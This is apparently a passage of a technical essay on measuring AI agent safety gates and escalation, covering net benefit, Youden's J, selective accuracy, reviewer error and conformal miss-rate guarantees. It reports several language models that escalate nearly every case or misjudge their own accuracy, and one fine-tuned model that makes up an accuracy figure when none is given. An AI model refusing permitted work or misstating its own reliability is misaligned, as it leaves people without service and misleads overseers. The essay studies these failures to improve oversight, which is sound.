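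The threshold applies to probabilities, and a judge's score from 0 to 100 is not necessarily a probability. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a cancer model whose predictions are divided by ten. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. Conversely, if a judge reports ten times the true probability, a gate with a 1% threshold will flag calls whose real risk is just over 0.1%.

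### Net benefit, with always-block as a competitor

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that brings these costs into the evaluation of a medical test. For a gate with recall R and false-positive rate F,

net benefit = R·b − F·(1 − b)·w,

where w is c_FP/c_FN, the cost of a false block as a fraction of the cost of a miss. The result is in units of violations caught per call, after a deduction for false alarms. Peirce had already written down an average profit per prediction in 1884, and net benefit is that formula divided by the profit from one hit.

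A decision curve plots a test's net benefit over a range of cost ratios, alongside that of two defaults, "treat all" and "treat none". For a gate, the defaults are always-block and always-allow. Always-allow has a net benefit of zero, and always-block has b − (1 − b)w. If the gate escalates instead of blocking, always-block means that a person approves every call.

The next table gives net benefit per 10,000 calls, of which 100 are violations. The useful gate from the first section has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. For the five-score judge, the table uses the threshold with the highest net benefit at each cost ratio.

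| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Always-allow | Always-block | Useful gate | Five-score judge (best threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −395 | 85 | 55 (90) |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 75 (70) |
| 500 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 89 (50) |
| 2,000 | 0 | 95 | 90 | 96 (30) |
| 5,000 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 98 (10) |

As misses become worse relative to false blocks, the judge's best threshold falls, and heavy flagging becomes the right choice. When a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false block, the judge should flag about 60% of authorized calls. In the last row, the best threshold flags every call. Only 1 of the 3,961 calls that score 10 is a violation, so stopping them is worthwhile once a miss is worse than 3,960 false blocks. The operator could then flag every call without the judge and get the same outcomes.

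The defense of heavy flagging therefore supports a low threshold, but not the gate. Vickers and colleagues require a test to beat both defaults, always-allow and always-block, before anyone uses it. A gate that flags 98% of each class fails this requirement at every cost ratio. It does worse than always-allow when false blocks matter enough, and worse than always-block when they matter less. At a cost ratio of exactly 99, all three tie at zero.

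A gate can discriminate well and still be worse than always-block. The useful gate has a J of 0.89, but it lets 10 violations through, so always-block is better if a miss is more than about 980 times as bad as a false block. Lowering the gate's threshold may fix this, if its scores are available. Vickers and colleagues' hypothetical cancer test has the same problem. It catches 40% of high-grade cancers and wrongly flags 10% of men without one, in a population where 10% have the disease. Biopsying everyone is better if missing a cancer is more than 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

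When always-block is the baseline, the lead is easier to understand as false blocks avoided. At a ratio of 500, the five-score judge with a threshold of 50 blocks 6,930 fewer authorized calls than always-block does. It also misses five violations, which count as 2,500 false blocks, so its net lead is 4,430 false blocks per 10,000 calls.

Running the judge also takes time and money, which always-block avoids. Vickers and Elkin's method accounts for this with a deduction called test harm. The evaluator estimates the most cases worth testing with a perfect test to find one true positive, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number. If an operator would run a perfect judge on at most 10,000 calls to catch one violation, the deduction is one violation per 10,000 calls. In the row for 2,000, this deduction cancels the five-score judge's lead over always-block.

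Net benefit gives every false block the same weight, no matter how many there are, and this favors heavy flagging. A single false block may only force a retry, but an agent whose every action is blocked, including retries, finishes nothing. An operator who sets the ratio at 5,000 because one false block does little harm may be underestimating the harm per block when the gate blocks thousands in a row. The ratio should reflect the harm of false blocks at the rate the gate would produce them.

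### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Operators who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree on how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can then use recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of violations a judge catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of authorized calls. Random scores catch 1% of violations at that threshold, so a judge with no signal can't score well. The metric also doesn't depend on the ratio of violations to authorized calls.

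*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) reports this metric for a classifier built for a gate on genome-editing plans, including plans written by AI agents. The classifier had to tell harmless stand-ins for toxin sequences from benign sequences. It caught 72% of the stand-ins (confidence interval 43% to 89%) at a false-positive rate of 1.105%. The held-out set had 362 benign sequences, so the false-positive rate could only change in steps of about 0.28 percentage points, and the closest possible rate to 1% was four false alarms.

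That example also shows that the metric is fragile at low rates. A few of the highest-scoring benign cases determine the threshold, so one more or one fewer can shift recall noticeably. Similar cases make this worse because they add less information than their number suggests. Ali and colleagues' gate refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on its false-refusal rate if the plans are independent. But the plans came from only three templates, and counting each template as one observation raises the bound to 63%. The count of zero also covers only refusals, and the gate can flag plans for review instead.

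Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't reflect the threshold the operator uses. The five-score judge has 60% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and that figure is the same even if an operator deploys it with a threshold of 10, where it flags every call. The 72% that Ali and colleagues report doesn't describe the gate they released, because that gate doesn't include the classifier they tested. A yes/no judge may have no result to report, because a judge that flags 60% of authorized calls can only reach a 1% false-positive rate by discarding most of its flags at random.

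The false-alarm rate also needs to fit the volume of traffic. At 1%, 9,900 authorized calls produce 99 false alarms, which one reviewer could handle, but 10 million calls produce about 100,000.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from a false-positive rate of zero to some limit. It reflects recall at the false-positive rates an operator might use and excludes the part of the curve near (1, 1), which ordinary AUROC includes.

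The raw area is hard to interpret because its scale depends on the false-positive limit. With a limit of 10%, a perfect judge has an area of 0.1 and random scores have 0.005. Evaluators often rescale the area so that chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The five-score judge has a raw area of 0.068, or 0.83 after rescaling. Readers need to know both the limit and whether the area was rescaled.

Partial AUROC averages recall over a range of false-positive rates, which is useful when the operator hasn't chosen a threshold. It also depends less on a few benign cases than recall at a single rate does. However, high recall at a false-positive rate of 8% can make up for poor recall at 1%, even if the operator can tolerate only 1%. Like recall at a fixed rate, partial AUROC is calculated from the judge's scores, so it would not change if the operator set the threshold low enough to block every call.

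### Why J's equal weights are not a cost model

J uses the deployed threshold, so it exposes a gate that flags everything. Problems start when evaluators use it to choose a threshold or to rank gates that do discriminate. J gives equal weight to recall and the false-positive rate, but it does not necessarily treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Youden thought it did, and Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, quotes him as saying that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives".

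Smits shows that this is true only when half the cases are positive. At any other proportion, a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false-positive rate represent different numbers of calls. With 100 violations and 9,900 authorized calls, one point of recall is one violation, while one point of false-positive rate is 99 authorized calls. When J is maximized, one miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms. If violations made up 25% of calls, one miss would count as much as three false alarms.

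A gate with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has the same J, 0.89, as one with 95% recall and a 6% false-positive rate. In the 10,000-call example, the second gate catches five more violations but raises 495 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra violation caught. An operator who considers one miss as bad as 500 false blocks should prefer the second gate, while one who considers it as bad as 20 should prefer the first.

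The implied ratio is (1 − b)/b, where always-block and always-allow break even, so J is zero for both. In the net-benefit table, the row for 99 is J multiplied by 100. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalized Youden index that uses weights based on costs and prevalence instead of equal weights. For a gate, maximizing this index is equivalent to maximizing net benefit.

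J is also a poor guide to precision when violations are rare. Australia's CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* notes that J approaches recall for rare events. Finley's J of 0.52 is close to his recall of 0.55, though 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong. A gate that flags 98% of authorized calls has a false-positive rate far too high for J to be close to recall. J is therefore much more useful for detecting a gate that flags nearly everything than for choosing between two selective ones.

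Smits doesn't reject the index outright, but advises stating the cost ratio and choosing the threshold from it, or postponing the choice if the costs are still unknown. During development, AUROC is enough to show whether a test can predict anything.

### The smallest set of numbers

Four counts at the deployed threshold are enough to expose a gate that doesn't discriminate: total violations, violations flagged, total authorized calls and authorized calls flagged. Peirce started from nearly the same idea, treating two forecasting methods as equally successful if they produced the same hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives in the long run.

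Suppose a developer reports 98% recall, 80% precision and an F1 of 0.88. The gate could have flagged 784 of 800 violations and 196 of 200 authorized calls. Both rates are 98%, so Youden's J is zero, and flagging 98% of calls at random would do as well.

The counts also show how much evidence there is that a gate discriminates. When a gate flags nearly everything, that evidence lies in the few calls it allows. If a gate picks n calls to allow at random from a large test set, the probability that all of them are authorized is about (1 − b)^n, where b is the base rate of violations. At a base rate of 1%, about 300 allowed calls, all authorized, are needed to bring this probability below 5%. In a test set with equal numbers of violations and authorized calls, five are enough. A balanced test set inflates F1, but it can test discrimination with far fewer allowed calls, as long as the evaluator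 reports the two rates separately.

If the gate produces scores, recall at a false-positive rate the operator could accept also helps distinguish a bad threshold from a judge whose scores don't separate violations from authorized calls. For a gate that flags 99% of violations and 91% of authorized calls, recall of 60% at a 1% false-positive rate would suggest that the threshold is the problem, while recall of about 1% would suggest that the judge is.

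## Selective accuracy when few cases are decided automatically

Selective accuracy, a gate's accuracy on the calls it doesn't escalate, can be 99% even if the gate escalates nearly everything at random.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

The theory of classifiers that may decline to answer is much older than AI agents. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) gave the field its current vocabulary, including the term "risk-coverage trade-off".

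Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier with a selection function g, which is 1 when the classifier's answer stands and 0 when it abstains. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[ℓ·g] / E[g].

Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. Raising the confidence required to accept an answer lowers coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

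A gate decides a call automatically when it allows or blocks it, so a gate that blocks every call has 100% coverage and, when violations are rare, very low selective accuracy. Heavy escalation is much harder to detect from selective accuracy, which leaves out escalated calls. In the examples below, the gate escalates every call it flags, so coverage is one minus the flag rate, and selective accuracy is the share of allowed calls that are authorized.

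### What random escalation scores

According to *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), rejecting more examples reduces selective risk, but this is true only if the rejections are related to the errors. If a gate keeps each call with probability c, regardless of its content, then E[ℓ·g] = c·E[ℓ] and E[g] = c, so the selective risk is E[ℓ], the same as with no escalation.

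In the 10,000-call example, a gate that escalates 98% of calls at random allows 200, of which about 2 are violations. Its selective accuracy is 99%, the same as for a gate that allows every call. In 13% of runs, the random gate escalates all 100 violations, and its selective accuracy is 100%.

The right baseline for a selective gate is therefore random escalation at the same coverage. The next table compares the five-score judge with this baseline, now treating every flag as an escalation.

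| Threshold | Coverage | Violations allowed | Violations allowed by random escalation | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 99.00% |
| 90 | 98% | 40 | 98 | 99.59% |
| 70 | 89% | 15 | 89 | 99.83% |
| 50 | 69% | 5 | 69 | 99.93% |
| 30 | 40% | 1 | 40 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Random escalation has an expected selective accuracy of 99.00% in every row but the last. The judge's whole advantage fits into the remaining percentage point, so it is easier to see in the errors. Dividing the judge's selective risk by the base rate gives

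selective risk / base rate = miss rate / coverage.

This ratio is 1 for random escalation. At a threshold of 50, the judge misses 5% of violations at 69% coverage, which gives a ratio of 0.07. An allowed call is therefore about 14 times less likely to be a violation than a random call.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments pass this test easily. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and it was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective version answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. Abstaining at random on the same share of images would have left an error rate of about 6.5%.

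### Zero errors in a small sample

When a classifier escalates every action, it decides no cases automatically, so its selective accuracy is 0/0. Some other definitions give a number here. For example, the lecture notes *Selective Prediction* point out that a classifier that refuses every case has a misclassification rate of 0 and is useless. An evaluator should report the result as undefined, because software that fills in 0% error would rank that classifier first.

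Just above zero coverage, the number exists but means little. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound for the true error rate, given k errors in m accepted cases. With no errors, the upper bound b at 95% confidence solves

(1 − b)^m = 0.05.

For 200 allowed calls with no violations, the upper bound b on the violation rate is 1.49%. The true rate could therefore exceed the 1% base rate, so the perfect record doesn't show that the gate does better than chance. With 2 violations among the 200, the bound is about 3.1%.

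Heavy escalation makes a gate's selective accuracy easier to inflate and harder to verify. Bringing the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate below 1% requires 299 clean calls, so a gate with 2% coverage needs a test set of about 15,000 calls. To show that its allowed calls are ten times safer than average, the gate would need about 3,000 clean calls and a test set of 150,000.

Searching for a good threshold on the same data weakens the evidence further. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds it tries.

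One safeguard is to set a minimum coverage in advance. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that a developer can either cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. With a minimum coverage of 70%, for example, a gate can't improve its score by escalating almost everything.

### Areas under the risk-coverage curve

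The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Scores that carry no information about which decisions are wrong give a flat curve at the overall error rate, so their AURC equals that rate. In the 10,000-call example, the AURC of such scores is 0.01, compared with about 0.0009 for the five-score judge.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because selective risk is divided by coverage. If N cases are ranked from most to least confident, a wrong answer at rank i raises the selective risk at every coverage from i/N upward, which adds about ln(N/i)/N to the AURC. With 10,000 calls, one violation ranked as the safest call adds about 0.001, more than the five-score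 judge's entire AURC. A violation in the middle of the ranking adds a fourteenth as much.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the number of wrong accepted answers divided by all cases, including rejected ones. The area under the generalized risk curve is the AUGRC. A wrong answer at rank i now adds about (1 − i/N)/N, so the most confident error counts only twice as much as one in the middle. Uninformative scores have an AUGRC of half the error rate, which is 0.005 in the example, while the five-score judge has about 0.0007. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scoring methods on six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the methods' rankings on five of the datasets.

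AUGRC has a drawback, however, for a gate that escalates nearly everything. Generalized risk can't exceed coverage, so it is small at low coverage no matter how bad the decisions are. If a judge ranked all 100 violations as the 100 safest calls, coverage from 0 to 2% would contribute 0.017 to its AURC but only 0.00015 to its AUGRC. AURC is more sensitive to errors in this range, which is the one that matters to an operator who plans to allow only the safest 2% of calls, but it is also noisier there.

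Generalized risk is misleading at a single threshold because escalating calls at random lowers it. Randomly escalating 98% of calls lets through 2 violations per 10,000 calls, a generalized risk of 0.02% compared with 1% for always-allow. Escalating every call brings the risk to zero. Traub and colleagues propose generalized risk only for averaging over thresholds. Neither area depends on the threshold the operator chose, and neither does AUROC.

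### System accuracy and the perfect reviewer

Some developers count the reviewers' decisions too. If a gate has coverage c and selective accuracy a, and reviewers decide a share h of the escalated cases correctly, the accuracy of the whole system is

system accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues use this formula in *READY or Not* (2026) to evaluate agents together with their reviewers. If h is 1, system accuracy is one minus the generalized risk, and escalating everything gives 100%. More generally, escalating everything gives higher system accuracy than a gate whenever reviewers are more accurate than the gate is on the calls it decides itself.

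The next table applies the formula to the 10,000-call example, first with perfect reviewers and then with reviewers who get 2% of cases wrong. The last column gives the total cost with the fallible reviewers, counting 1 for each review and 50 for each wrong final decision.

| Rule | Coverage | System accuracy, perfect reviewers | System accuracy, 2% reviewer error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-allow | 100% | 99.00% | 99.00% | 5,000 |
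| Escalate everything | 0% | 100.00% | 98.00% | 20,000 |
| Random escalation of 98% | 2% | 99.98% | 98.02% | 19,700 |
| Useful gate | 98% | 99.90% | 99.86% | 880 |

With perfect reviewers, the useful gate is worse than random escalation. It is better if reviewers get even 2% of cases wrong, because they then make about 200 mistakes when a gate escalates everything and about 4 with the useful gate.

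A single reviewer error rate is a simplification. When a gate escalates everything, a reviewer who approves every request without reading it is 99% accurate, because only 1% of the requests are violations. The same reviewer is right on only 52% of the requests that the useful gate escalates. Chatrath and colleagues note that h can also change with the threshold, because a more selective gate may send reviewers harder cases. An evaluator should measure reviewers' accuracy separately on violations and on authorized calls, and at the flag rate they will face in use, since fatigue may make them less accurate at higher rates.

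### When escalating is worth the cost

Under the rule in the first section, a confidence-based gate escalates when the estimated probability p of being right is below 1 − c/w, where c is now the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong decision. The rule derives from Chow's model, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. The rule is the escalation counterpart of the Bayes threshold for blocking.

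That version assumes perfect reviewers. If reviewers err at rate e, acting still has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, but escalating now costs c + e·w. Escalating is cheaper when

p < 1 − e − c/w.

When a wrong decision costs 50 reviews, the threshold is 98% with perfect reviewers and 96% with reviewers who err 2% of the time.

For a gate with no signal, p is 99% for every call in the example. If reviewers are perfect, escalating everything is worthwhile once a wrong decision costs more than 100 reviews. If reviewers err 2% of the time, it is never worthwhile, because they introduce more mistakes than they remove. This conclusion depends on all mistakes costing the same. If a missed violation is far worse than a wrongly refused call, reviewers who catch most violations may be worth having even if they often refuse legitimate work.

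*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A gate could use this approach by requiring more confidence to allow a call than to block it.

For a simple version of the problem, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by μ behaves as though its threshold were lower by μ. With a correct threshold of 75%, an agent that is 10 points overconfident acts whenever its actual chance of being right is at least 65%, and one that is 10 points underconfident escalates whenever that chance is below 85%. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

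### How miscalibration changes what models escalate

To measure these biases, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether people would call a comment toxic, which of two films a user would prefer, and whom a self-driving car should save in a dilemma. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. In most runs, it also received a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case. Most conditions had 250 scenarios.

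All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. It was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, meaning that their fitted lines stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy.

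They then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but they were 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. Confidence alone didn't predict escalation. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most cases.

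Coverage was lowest on the driving dilemmas. With the hint, Llama 3.3 70B acted on 2.3% of them and Mistral Small 24B on 1.8%. Without it, coverage fell to 0.1% and 0.0%. The study reports each model's accuracy on all its predictions, between 67% and 72% for these two, but not its accuracy on the cases it acted on. A model that escalated at random would be expected to match its overall accuracy on those cases, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the models acted on the cases they were more likely to get right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider the high escalation rates appropriate because the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer.

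Next they tried to correct the behavior by telling the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty, given the hint. Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.0% at baseline and 78.8% when it was also allowed to reason at length. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%. They did not include a baseline that escalates everything, which would score the share of cases where the hinted accuracy was below 75%. Without that share, it is unclear how much of either model's score could be matched by always giving the same answer.

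The final experiment shows why this baseline matters. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost, with the cost ratio of a wrong decision to an escalation ranging from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly almost every time. When they removed the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and still scored about 84%. With an estimate in that range, the rule escalates every case at ratios of 8 or more and acts on every case at a ratio of 2, and those constant answers were mostly correct. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on the case, the model scored between 48% and 68%.

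### Freezing the threshold before the test

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts and a confidence percentage. The system accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

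The researchers split the cases into two halves of 375. On the development half, they chose the threshold with the highest coverage that kept system accuracy at least 5 points above the target. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy reached the target. No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

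The table shows seven systems at a target of 76%. Selective accuracy is calculated from the published review rates and system accuracies, and accuracy on all cases is calculated from the published success rates for each verdict. The last column shows the coverage at which random escalation would have met the same requirement on the development half.

| System | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage with random escalation |
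|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 82.1% | 75.5% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 83.7% | 75.2% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 78.1% | 69.3% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 63% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 38% | 83.2% | 64.3% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 32% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 37% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0% | undefined | 74.4% | 47% |

Random escalation would, on average, give a selective accuracy equal to the accuracy on all cases. The six systems that accepted any cases all did better than that, and Qwen-3.7-Plus gained the most, 19 points. But random escalation could have met the required system accuracy of 76% with at least as much coverage as Qwen-3.7-Plus, and with more than Kimi-K2.7-Code. This is because these systems use few distinct confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can escalate many cases at once and overshoot the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus, for example, reached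 a system accuracy of 87.4%. Escalating only a random subset of the cases that share a confidence value would avoid much of this overshoot.

Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most extreme case. No threshold short of full review met the development requirement, so it qualified by escalating all 375 test cases. Its system accuracy was therefore exactly the 90% assumed for reviewers, the highest of all 16 systems. The confidence bound was also 90%, because the calculation treats that assumed accuracy as certain. GLM-5.2, which had the highest coverage, had the widest margin of error and failed to qualify. Chatrath and colleagues recognize this problem and label Gemini-3.1-Pro's result "not a deployment". They compare systems by how much review each one needs.

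They mainly compare GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, which were almost equally accurate on the development half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2% of test cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. The researchers attribute this difference to Sonnet 5's more informative confidence. This explanation is plausible for the review rates, since they set both thresholds on the development half. On the test half, however, Sonnet 5 was about 6 points more accurate before any escalation, and both systems gained 8 to 9 points over random escalation. Much of Sonnet 5's lead in selective accuracy on the test half therefore comes from its more accurate verdicts rather than from how it selects cases to escalate.

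The study also reports AURC, which should be compared with the same baseline. Kimi-K2.7-Code and Gemini-3.1-Pro both had an AURC of 0.261 on the development half. Uninformative confidence scores would have given 0.341 for Kimi-K2.7-Code and 0.291 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, so Kimi-K2.7-Code's confidence was considerably more useful. Its AUROC for predicting a correct verdict was also higher, at 0.661 compared with 0.563 for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

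The assumed accuracy of reviewers strongly affects how much the systems escalate. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 accuracy targets, which gave 496 combinations of system and target. With reviewers assumed to be 90% accurate, the average review rate was 53%. With 80% accurate reviewers, it rose to 76%, and 311 of the 496 combinations escalated every case. For each frozen threshold, they therefore also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still qualify. At the 76% accuracy target, Opus 5 qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 69% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Luna requires 89%, just under the assumed 90%.

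## Why a guaranteed miss rate can force a gate to block everything

Before a gate goes live, its operator may want a guarantee that it will miss no more than, say, 5% of violations. Conformal calibration can provide that guarantee for any judge, however accurate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal methods in the late 1990s, and *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended them to miss rates and many other kinds of error. Blocking every call always satisfies the guarantee, and the standard method does this when the operator has too few known violations.

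### Setting the threshold from known violations

The operator starts with n known violations that nobody used to build or tune the judge. The judge scores them, and any violation that scores below a given threshold counts as a miss. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate.

The added 1 counts the next violation as a miss. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old violations and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new violation's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. If the threshold is the kth-lowest score in the sample, the gate misses the new violation only when its score is among the k lowest of the n + 1, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1). With 99 known violations and a 5% target, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score and the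 gate may miss the four violations below it.

The method can come very close to its target when there is plenty of data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to calibrate a program that marks gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87%.

The next table applies the method to the five-score judge, with its 100 violations as the calibration sample.

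| Target miss rate | Misses permitted | Highest valid threshold | Actual misses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 90 | 40 | 1% |
| 20% | 19 | 70 | 15 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 50 | 5 | 30% |
| 5% | 4 | 30 | 1 | 60% |
| 1% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A threshold of 50 misses 5 of the 100 violations, and the adjustment raises that miss rate from 5% to 6/101, or 5.9%. That is too high, and the judge gives no scores between 30 and 50, so the threshold has to drop to 30, which doubles the false-positive rate. With a 1% target, a single violation that scored 10 forces the gate to flag every call, even though the judge's AUROC is about 0.94.

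### The minimum number of violations

Even if the gate misses nothing in the sample, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1). It can't meet the target unless

n ≥ 1/target − 1.

A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 violations. With 18, the adjusted miss rate would be 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the gate caught all of them. No score threshold meets the target, so the method selects the strictest setting, which is to block everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 violations. If 1% of calls are violations, an operator would have to label about 1,900 calls to find 19 violations and about 9,900 to find 99.

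The minimum depends only on the target, so a better judge doesn't lower it. Ray's four Qwen judges had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.998, yet all four blocked every call when the target was 5%. With a 10% target, the best of them blocked only 4% of authorized calls and missed 3.8% of violations. Ray treats the 5% result as "an argument for more violation data", not as a weakness of the method.

With the minimum number of known violations needed for the guarantee, the threshold equals the lowest score among them, so one unusual case can determine what the gate blocks. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which calibrated warning systems for drivers and robots, found that a modest margin above this minimum was enough in practice. It suggests using 1.5/target − 1 unsafe examples, or about 30 for a target miss rate of 5%. With a good predictor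 of danger, many of the systems gave false warnings in less than 1% of safe situations.

An operator with fewer violations than the minimum can avoid blocking everything by adding randomness. With nine violations, a threshold at the lowest score guarantees a miss rate of 10%. If the gate applies that threshold to a random half of calls and flags the other half regardless of score, the guaranteed rate falls to 5%, but the gate then flags at least half of all authorized calls. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the order of the scores, even a randomized one, must have a false-positive rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε, where T is the number of known violations and ε is the target miss rate. For a 5% target, that minimum is 50% with nine violations and 10% with 17. Randomness is awkward in an agent's gate, though, because an agent that resubmits a flagged call may get it through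 on a later attempt.

### A miss budget for a whole task

An operator may care less about single calls than about whether any violation gets through during a task. If an episode has H steps and the operator accepts a probability δ that at least one violation gets through, Ray gives each step a target of δ/H. This works even if the gate's misses tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

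With a 5% budget and 20 steps, the target per step is 0.25%, and the minimum number of violations rises from 19 to 399. *ScopeJudge* has 4,897 labeled calls, but only about 377 are violations, so even that dataset would fall short. For an episode of 49 calls, the average length in *ScopeJudge*, the minimum is 979.

Unlimited data would remove the minimum, but the target would still be strict. With a 5% budget over 20 violations in a row, Ray's simulated judge from earlier let at least one through in 4.86% of episodes. Under the normal model, a gate with that miss rate would flag about 62% of authorized calls.

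Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing the budget. The operator gives each recorded episode the lowest score among its violations, because the gate misses at least one violation exactly when that score is below the threshold. The earlier formula then applies to episodes instead of calls, so 19 episodes can support a 5% budget regardless of their length. However, whole recorded episodes must be exchangeable with future ones, which Ray notes is a stronger assumption than exchangeability of single steps. This assumption could fail if an agent changes its plans after a block.

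Whole-episode calibration can also produce a gate that allows everything, because an episode without violations counts as safe at every threshold. Suppose an operator records 999 ordinary episodes, of which 30 contain a violation. A gate that allows everything then has an adjusted failure rate of 31/1,000, or 3.1%, which meets the 5% budget. Calibrating only on episodes that contain a violation prevents this, but the operator then needs at least 19 such episodes.

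### Why the guarantee does not limit false alarms

The calibration uses no authorized calls, so it can't limit how many of them the gate blocks. A gate that blocks everything misses nothing, so its guarantee is valid. Ray writes that the theorem "certifies risk, not proximity to the population ROC frontier", where the frontier is the best tradeoff the available information allows.

Robot safety filters with the same guaranteed miss rate can differ widely in how many safe moves they refuse. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with one randomly placed block. A filter checked each planned move and made the ball brake if the move looked unsafe. The researchers built three filters that encoded the camera images differently, then calibrated each to a 2% miss rate on 598 unsafe moves.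 All three missed about 2% of unsafe moves in testing, but two refused 30% and 32% of the safe ones, while the third refused 16%. The researchers point out that even a poorly trained classifier gets the same guarantee, usually with more refusals.

The experiment also shows that the guaranteed rate is an average over all kinds of violation. One filter's encoding had lost nearly all trace of the block. That filter missed 1.8% of unsafe moves overall but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. A gate for agents could likewise meet a 2% target while missing most violations of a rare kind.

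Rescaling the judge's scores into better probabilities does little to reduce false alarms. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies gates that decide which inputs a simpler model may handle. Rescaling cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of inputs passed to the simpler model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. That share depended mainly on how well the scores ranked the inputs.

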